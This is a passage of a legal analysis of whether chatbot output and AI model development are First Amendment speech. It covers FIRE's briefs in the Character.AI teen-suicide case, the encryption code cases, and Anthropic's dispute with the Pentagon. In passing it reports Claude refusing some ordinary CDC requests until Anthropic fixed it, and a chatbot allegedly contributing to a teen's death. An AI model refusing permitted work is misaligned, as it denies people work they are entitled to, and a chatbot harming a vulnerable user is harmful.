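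*Zeran* shows how long an early ruling can last, but it doesn't clearly support an early appeal. That ruling came from an appeals court, where FIRE wanted to send *Garcia*, while Conway's order bound no other judge. In a public summary of its brief, FIRE says that "fortunately" the *Zeran* court got the law right. If it had got the law wrong, a quick appeal would have made the mistake harder to undo. Someone who expected the appeals court to rule against AI companies could have used the same history to argue for waiting.

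FIRE also wrote as if Conway had decided that output is not speech, though she had made no such ruling and Character Technologies could have raised the defense again once there was evidence. In its brief, FIRE referred to her "contrary finding" and warned at length about the consequences of "holding that LLM output is not speech." The trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress similarly described a ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output.

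But deferring the question did put the company at a disadvantage. A constitutional defense is worth much more if it ends a suit before years of legal fees, and a company that can't get an early ruling may restrict its chatbot to avoid being sued. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, made this point more accurately than FIRE did, in a brief filed the same day. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) warned that even a temporary ruling "refraining from deciding" the question could encourage governments to regulate what chatbots tell people.

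The two groups took no position on who should win the case. They said that protecting output as speech would neither settle how strictly courts should review a restriction nor rule out liability. FIRE was less careful. Early in its brief, it said that a ruling for the company "may" end the case, but in the conclusion it called the First Amendment "dispositive of this litigation." That is hard to reconcile with FIRE's view that the usual exceptions apply to AI output.

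### Developers and the Barrett concurrence

FIRE mainly criticized Conway's reasoning for overlooking the developer. In a footnote, however, it conceded that the defendants had "raised the First Amendment rights of only users." Judges normally decide the arguments the parties make, so it seems unfair to blame Conway for not developing a theory that Character Technologies left out.

FIRE had a partial answer. It argued that nobody can ask whether something is expressive without asking who is expressing it. Conway had also quoted Barrett's question about whether a "human being with First Amendment rights" had made a choice, and for a chatbot the most obvious candidates are the people who built it. So Conway relied on a question about developers in a case where no one had argued for them, which was a reason for her caution about the answer.

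The other civil liberties groups objected more directly, addressing the rights the company had actually raised. They argued that a listener's right to receive information doesn't depend on whether the source has rights or whether the information is "inherently 'expressive'". If that is correct, Conway shouldn't have required the company to prove the output was expressive after accepting that it could assert its users' rights. *Lamont* and the other precedents, which involved human authors, don't settle whether the groups are right.

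FIRE correctly pointed out that Barrett wrote her concurrence only for herself, about facts that weren't before the Court, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. Barrett was also discussing software that removes other people's posts, which differs from a chatbot that writes its own replies. Conway called the concurrence "instructive" and did not treat it as binding, but she gave very little other reasoning for her conclusion.

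FIRE then answered Barrett's question by arguing that an LLM carries out human choices just as a simpler algorithm does, because people select its training material and reward the answers they want. FIRE said they teach the model to construct "the outputs that the developer intends." It also quoted the complaint, in which Garcia called the chatbot's messages the defendants' own "words."

This is awkward for Garcia, because her lawyers needed the words to be the company's when assigning blame and no one's when the company claimed protection. It is also awkward for Character Technologies, because Garcia could prove fault much more easily if the company intended the messages Sewell received. How far training determines a particular reply is also partly a question of fact, but FIRE had told the court that no facts were needed.

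FIRE supported its answer with *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a suit claiming that video game companies had made their games addictive. A month before Conway's ruling, a federal judge in Illinois had ruled that the First Amendment applied because people had developed the algorithms, which generated "words and images" that their "human creators intended." That ruling helps FIRE only if an LLM's creators also intend the words it generates, which Salib denies.

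*Angelilli* is more useful against Conway's distinction between an app's design and its content. The plaintiffs had argued that the companies could fix the addictive features without changing the content. The judge compared this to ordering novelists not to end chapters on cliffhangers, on the theory that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the text. The same reasoning would apply to a rule against characters that stutter, but not to age checks, because checking a user's age doesn't alter the content.

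### Defamation and the older media cases

FIRE also argued that Conway's approach would undermine defamation law. People have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots. FIRE reasoned that making a false statement requires speech, so output that isn't speech can't defame anyone.

This doesn't quite follow. A false accusation can ruin someone's reputation whether or not the First Amendment covers the text. A court could treat a chatbot's sentence as a "statement" under state defamation law and still deny it constitutional protection. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) reports a similar ruling from a German court in June 2026. The court held Google liable for false information in its AI search summaries, while describing the text as the product of an algorithm and not an expression of anyone's conviction. Germany has no First Amendment, but the case shows a legal system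 can hold a company responsible for a machine's falsehoods without treating them as anyone's expression.

In the United States, denying protection would probably make it easier for plaintiffs to win, contrary to what FIRE suggests, because the constitutional limits on defamation suits would no longer protect the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which FIRE cites, a radio host sued over a false claim that he had embezzled money. Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he couldn't show the degree of fault that the Constitution requires. FIRE would have done better to argue that these protections depend on treating output as speech.

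FIRE also mentioned a suit against Meta by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck later sued Google, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get the case dismissed. A defamation suit can go forward whether or not the Constitution protects AI output, so that result alone doesn't show which view is right.

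FIRE was on firmer ground with a line of cases in which people blamed a book, song or broadcast for someone's violence or death:

- In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a Florida teenager who had killed a neighbor blamed television networks for making him addicted to violent programs. The court refused to impose a duty on the networks to prevent this.
- In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Company* (1981), a girl said that her attackers had copied a scene from a television film. A California court ruled for the network, reasoning that liability would make broadcasters avoid controversial material.
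- In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a murdered Texas police officer blamed a Tupac Shakur album that the killer had been listening to. They lost, and the court warned that a duty to police recordings would leave only the blandest music.

Conway herself cited *Zamora* and *Davidson*, but only to show that audiences have rights, and she did not discuss why the plaintiffs had lost. The closest precedent may be *Watters v. TSR* (1990), which Conway cited and FIRE's brief did not. In that case, a mother blamed her son's suicide on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and the publisher won. Conway used the case to explain why courts don't treat words as products, but did not mention that its facts resembled Garcia's.

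These cases don't necessarily decide *Garcia*. A television network sends the same program to everyone and can't tell which viewers are in danger, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person, often after that person has described their state of mind. The company may therefore be able to detect a crisis and interrupt the conversation. Conway also relied on a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, issued after *Zamora*, which held that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm has a duty to reduce it. But FIRE was right that courts have been very reluctant to hold publishers liable for an audience's reaction to a work, and Conway should have explained why a chatbot is different.

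### The failed appeal and the settlement

FIRE's brief played no part in the decision because outside groups need a judge's permission to file one, and Conway refused it. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported on 8 July 2025 that she had turned down four such requests, calling the briefs unhelpful. The requests came from FIRE, the two civil liberties groups and NetChoice, which had filed a second brief on Google's behalf.

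Garcia opposed the appeal, arguing that the speech question might be important or controversial but that answering it would do little to advance her case (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025). In mid-July, Conway refused to certify the appeal. She said that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025).

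Conway rejected FIRE's claims that the question was purely legal and that answering it would shorten the case. She seems to have been right that some of the suit would have survived, since a complaint about missing age checks doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's words are speech. An appeals court could still have considered the general question without studying Sewell's conversations, but it would have been harder to decide whether these particular outputs were protected or whether the First Amendment barred these particular claims.

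FIRE was right to warn, on its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* page, that waiting could leave the order untouched for years, "until (or even if)" the trial court finished its work. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims." Dawn reports that they did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general sought protections in that case for children and for users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections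 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. In July 2026 Navaroli found that American courts had still given no definitive guidance on whether chatbot output is speech. The following month, a federal judge in California considered a question close to one of Barrett's, when Meta, Google and TikTok challenged a state law on the feeds that social media companies show to children. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge denied First Amendment protection to algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting. Barrett had suggested that such algorithms might be different from ones that carry out an editorial policy. But the ruling is about choosing which posts to show, and a chatbot's developer could argue that it doesn't cover chatbots because they compose sentences.

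The lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting may lead to a more direct ruling on whether chatbot output is speech. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the company couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But if the judge agrees with either argument, OpenAI could win without a ruling on the speech question.

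## Is building an AI model protected speech?

Building a chatbot might be speech even if the chatbot's answers are not. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* claims First Amendment protection for both "the development and use of chatbots." The oldest legal support for protecting development comes from lawsuits over whether programmers could publish encryption software.

### The code cases

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. Posting the code on the internet counted as exporting it. Bernstein sued the State Department and later the Commerce Department. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that code is speech, according to Blockworks' *Code is speech*.

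In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians write equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before publishing. Courts are deeply suspicious of such rules because an official can suppress speech by delaying a decision. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought national security or foreign policy required it. They had no firm deadline for deciding an applicant's internal appeal, and no court could review the outcome.

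The majority ruled narrowly. It said much software is surely not expressive, and it did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the form that a computer runs. Later in 1999, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the government then settled and let Bernstein post the code before the full court could rule. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

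Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar problem. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. They added that courts should consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

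In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, under a federal law against distributing such tools. The appeals court agreed that code is speech because it "will often convey information capable of comprehension and assessment by a ..." a passage quoted in AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*. But DeCSS also unlocked DVDs, whether or not anyone read its code. Lyons explains that the law targeted this function, so the court applied only intermediate scrutiny. It upheld an order barring Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

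FIRE makes little use of these cases. In its explainer, FIRE says code is speech but names no decision. Neither its *Garcia* brief nor its June 2026 brief for Anthropic cites *Bernstein*, and Coleman didn't cite it to Kentucky's legislators. FIRE relies mainly on *Moody*, the 2024 social media case. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) also extended *Moody*'s reasoning about editorial judgment to LLMs.

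FIRE is probably wise to rely on *Moody*, which shifts the argument from what a model can do to what its developers chose. *Bernstein* isn't good law. Under *Corley*, the government faces an easier test whenever it regulates what a program does, which is a serious problem for anyone defending software that can write malware.

### Training, weights and safeguards

The code cases protect some parts of model development better than others. A researcher who publishes a training program, or a paper explaining it, is doing what Bernstein did. The cases are harder to apply to weights, the numbers that make up a model, often hundreds of billions of them. The training process sets these numbers, so no person writes them or can read them as a programmer reads source code.

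*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, concludes that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech.

The First Amendment protects music files, which are also long strings of numbers that nobody can read. But a music file stores a song that someone recorded, whereas weights store an ability to produce text that nobody has asked for yet. FIRE may do better by arguing that weights don't have to be speech to be protected. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although paper and ink express nothing by themselves. FIRE's "speech process" argument would similarly treat a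 ban on sharing weights as a limit on what people can write with them.

That argument works best for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading US developers keep their weights private and sell access to models on their own servers. A law requiring them to protect those weights from theft would have little effect on what anyone can say or read.

Safeguards have a better claim to be expression, at least when they reflect a view. FIRE's explainer gives the example of a model that refuses to write a script about why fascism is good but agrees to write one about why communism is good. FIRE calls such choices editorial decisions, and a law reversing them would plainly favor one political side. Anthropic trains Claude on a published "constitution" that sets out the values it wants the model to have. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating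 the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems. A filter that stops a model from producing working malware seems closer to *Corley*, because the main concern is what the malware does when someone runs it.

Calling all of this speech wouldn't exempt it from regulation. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that code is speech but points out that the government regulates a lot of speech.

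FIRE applied its view of model development to the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) as the 2025 legislative session began. The bill would have made developers, distributors and deployers liable for systems that might introduce a risk of "algorithmic discrimination," and required developers to publish regular risk reports. FIRE objected that developers would "handicap their models" to avoid any answer that someone might call discriminatory. It compared this to campuses where, in its experience, officials read anti-discrimination rules so broadly that students and faculty became afraid to speak.

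This worry is reasonable for chatbots, but the original bill mainly covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. In its own explainer, FIRE excludes automated screening of applicants from its argument. FIRE partly allowed for this by objecting to risk reports only where they concerned expressive output or expressive uses. Texas eventually passed a much narrower law, which covers discrimination only when it is intentional.

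### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

FIRE made its broadest argument about AI development in a case about military contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

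In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

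On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

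The label comes from a statute about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive military systems, but it doesn't authorize a wider boycott. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups filed a brief for Anthropic that month. EFF describes the question in the case as whether the government may coerce a private company to rewrite its code. In June, FIRE (2026) filed a second brief with EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association.

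The June brief begins by describing how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains the model to check and revise its answers against written principles, and to always refuse some requests, such as those for child exploitation material. FIRE argues that these safeguards are the company's expression because people at Anthropic chose the values behind them. It concludes that the government can't force a developer to remove them, just as it can't tell a newspaper what to print. FIRE calls such a demand compelled speech and cites *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that schools can't make children salute the flag.

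FIRE took the brief's description of Claude from "The Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum and the case for the 'separation of power and truth,'" an essay its president, Greg Lukianoff, published on 3 March. Lukianoff called Claude "a system that sits in the middle of human inquiry." The essay's title suggests a concern broader than one company's contract, that officials who can decide how such a system answers gain influence over what its users believe. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024) reports that he raised a related concern two years earlier, when he warned Congress about what AI and its regulation could do to "knowledge-creation."

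Two of the decisions that FIRE cites support its position less than its brief implies. FIRE quotes *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) on "human editorial directions," but the appeals court in that case left most of a California law on children's social media feeds in force. In *X.AI v. Bonta* (2026), Elon Musk's AI company challenged a California law on disclosing training data. FIRE cites the case only to show that the judge applied First Amendment scrutiny to the company's claims, but a law can survive such scrutiny.

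The larger difficulty is that the Pentagon wasn't asking Anthropic to retrain Claude. Judge Rita Lin found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit," which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using the model. Deleting two contract clauses wouldn't change Claude's outputs, although the brief describes a demand to change what Claude can be made to say and refuse.

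FIRE and its allies seem to have noticed the problem. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War*, which describes the March brief, says Hegseth's complaints were all about whether Anthropic would "delete or alter Claude's code." The June brief uses nearly the same sentence but says the complaints were about the usage policy.

An earlier incident is closer to what FIRE had in mind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Those refusals came from the model itself, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. If officials had threatened to ruin the company unless it retrained Claude to answer, the compelled speech argument would have fit the facts much better.

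FIRE's second argument is that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, which doesn't depend on whether safeguards are speech. Amodei had criticized the government's position in an essay, an interview and a public statement, all of which the First Amendment plainly protects. Hegseth then announced the punishment in a post attacking Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideological whims."

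### What the judge decided

On 26 March Lin blocked the measures while the case continued. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the government seemed driven by "a desire to make an example of Anthropic." According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), she also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers.

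On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a win without a trial, on retaliation and most of its other claims. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

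The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech, but Lin held that Anthropic was speaking when it explained its limits, and the reasons for them, to officials and the public. She found direct evidence of motive in the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and in a complaint in an internal memo that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department.

Lin also rejected the claim that the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused its terms. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the military gave the company a high-level security clearance. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Courts give the government more freedom to penalize a contractor's speech than a private citizen's, but Lin held that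 that rule didn't apply to an order cutting Anthropic off from all military contractors, and that Anthropic would have won even if it did.

EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) correctly says the ruling left open whether a company's choices about how its technology may be used are themselves protected speech. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's statements about its limits on use were protected, and wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding the company's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination.

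Lin's reasoning doesn't support FIRE's theory either. She treated Anthropic's "contracting position" as separate from its speech, and asked whether the position alone would have led to the punishment. If the restrictions were speech, she wouldn't have needed to ask, because punishing the company for its contracting position would also have been retaliation. But she never had to decide whether they were speech, since the government lost either way. She might have had to consider compelled speech more directly if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms.

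The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rules in a related case. After the August ruling, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to contest the ruling.

### A model that chooses targets

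In its June brief, FIRE describes a hypothetical that tests its own theory, in which the Pentagon gives Claude intelligence reports and has it identify targets, choose the weapons and launch missiles without human involvement. FIRE uses this example to show what Anthropic would have to accept if it gave up its principles.

Launching a missile is conduct. FIRE's explainer excludes self-driving cars from its argument because steering isn't expression, and guiding a missile seems no different. The steps before launch do produce text, including an intelligence summary and a list of targets. But a target list that goes straight into a weapon without anyone reading it works more like the code in *Corley* than like a newspaper.

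FIRE could reply that the expression lies in Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used this way, but the closest precedent, *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), is against it. Law schools wanted to exclude military recruiters in protest against the ban on openly gay service members, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities whose law schools did this. It reasoned that excluding a recruiter expresses nothing until the school explains why, and that the schools remained free to criticize the policy. In the same way, nobody could tell from Claude's absence from a weapons system whether Anthropic had objected or the Pentagon had bought another product. Amodei's explanation of the refusal was speech, and Lin made roughly the same distinction between the two.

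The brief's surveillance example supports FIRE's case somewhat better. In it, a safeguard stops officials from using Claude to find critical social media posts and identify their anonymous authors. The output would be a report that people read, so refusing to write it looks more like an editorial choice. FIRE says that forcing Anthropic to remove the safeguard would be demanding that it "silence itself." That seems strained, because Claude would write more without the safeguard. The anonymous critics would have the most to lose, and they have First Amendment rights whether or not the safeguard is speech.

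### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get official approval before releasing advanced models, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" in December 2026. Such a law would raise the question from *Bernstein* again.

If releasing a model is speech, a law that requires an agency's approval before release requires a license to publish. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, a licensing system must set short deadlines, put the burden of going to court on the censor, and provide a prompt judicial decision. A law that let an agency withhold approval indefinitely for vague safety reasons would fail for much the same reasons as the encryption rules.

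If releasing a model is more like selling a machine, the government has far more room to regulate it. The government can inspect a new airplane before it carries passengers, for example, without anyone considering that a prior restraint. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety rules as templates for licensing AI, but warns that licensing must still comply with the Constitution.

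The outcome may depend largely on what the regulator tests. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks by itself concerns what the model does, so *Corley* would support intermediate scrutiny. A test of whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent concerns the content of its answers. A test of whether it spreads "misinformation" would invite the political control that FIRE fears. A single approval process could include all three tests, and a court might uphold some and strike down others.

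Vagle recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That is sensible, since fixed deadlines, published criteria and quick access to a judge would protect developers from arbitrary refusals even if courts decide that they aren't.

FIRE takes no position on requiring approval before a model's release in its statement on TRAIGA, Coleman's testimony or the June brief. It comes closest when it objects to "preemptively saddling developers with broad liability" for what a model might produce. That objection concerns lawsuits after release, but FIRE would presumably object more strongly to a rule that could stop the release altogether.

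Federal officials already review some models before release without such a law. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework that the White House says it finalized on 1 August. The group sued a month later for records showing which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. A truly voluntary program restrains nobody, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which FIRE cites in its June brief, the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. The commission sent distributors notices that listed "objectionable" books and mentioned possible prosecution, and a distributor stopped selling the books.
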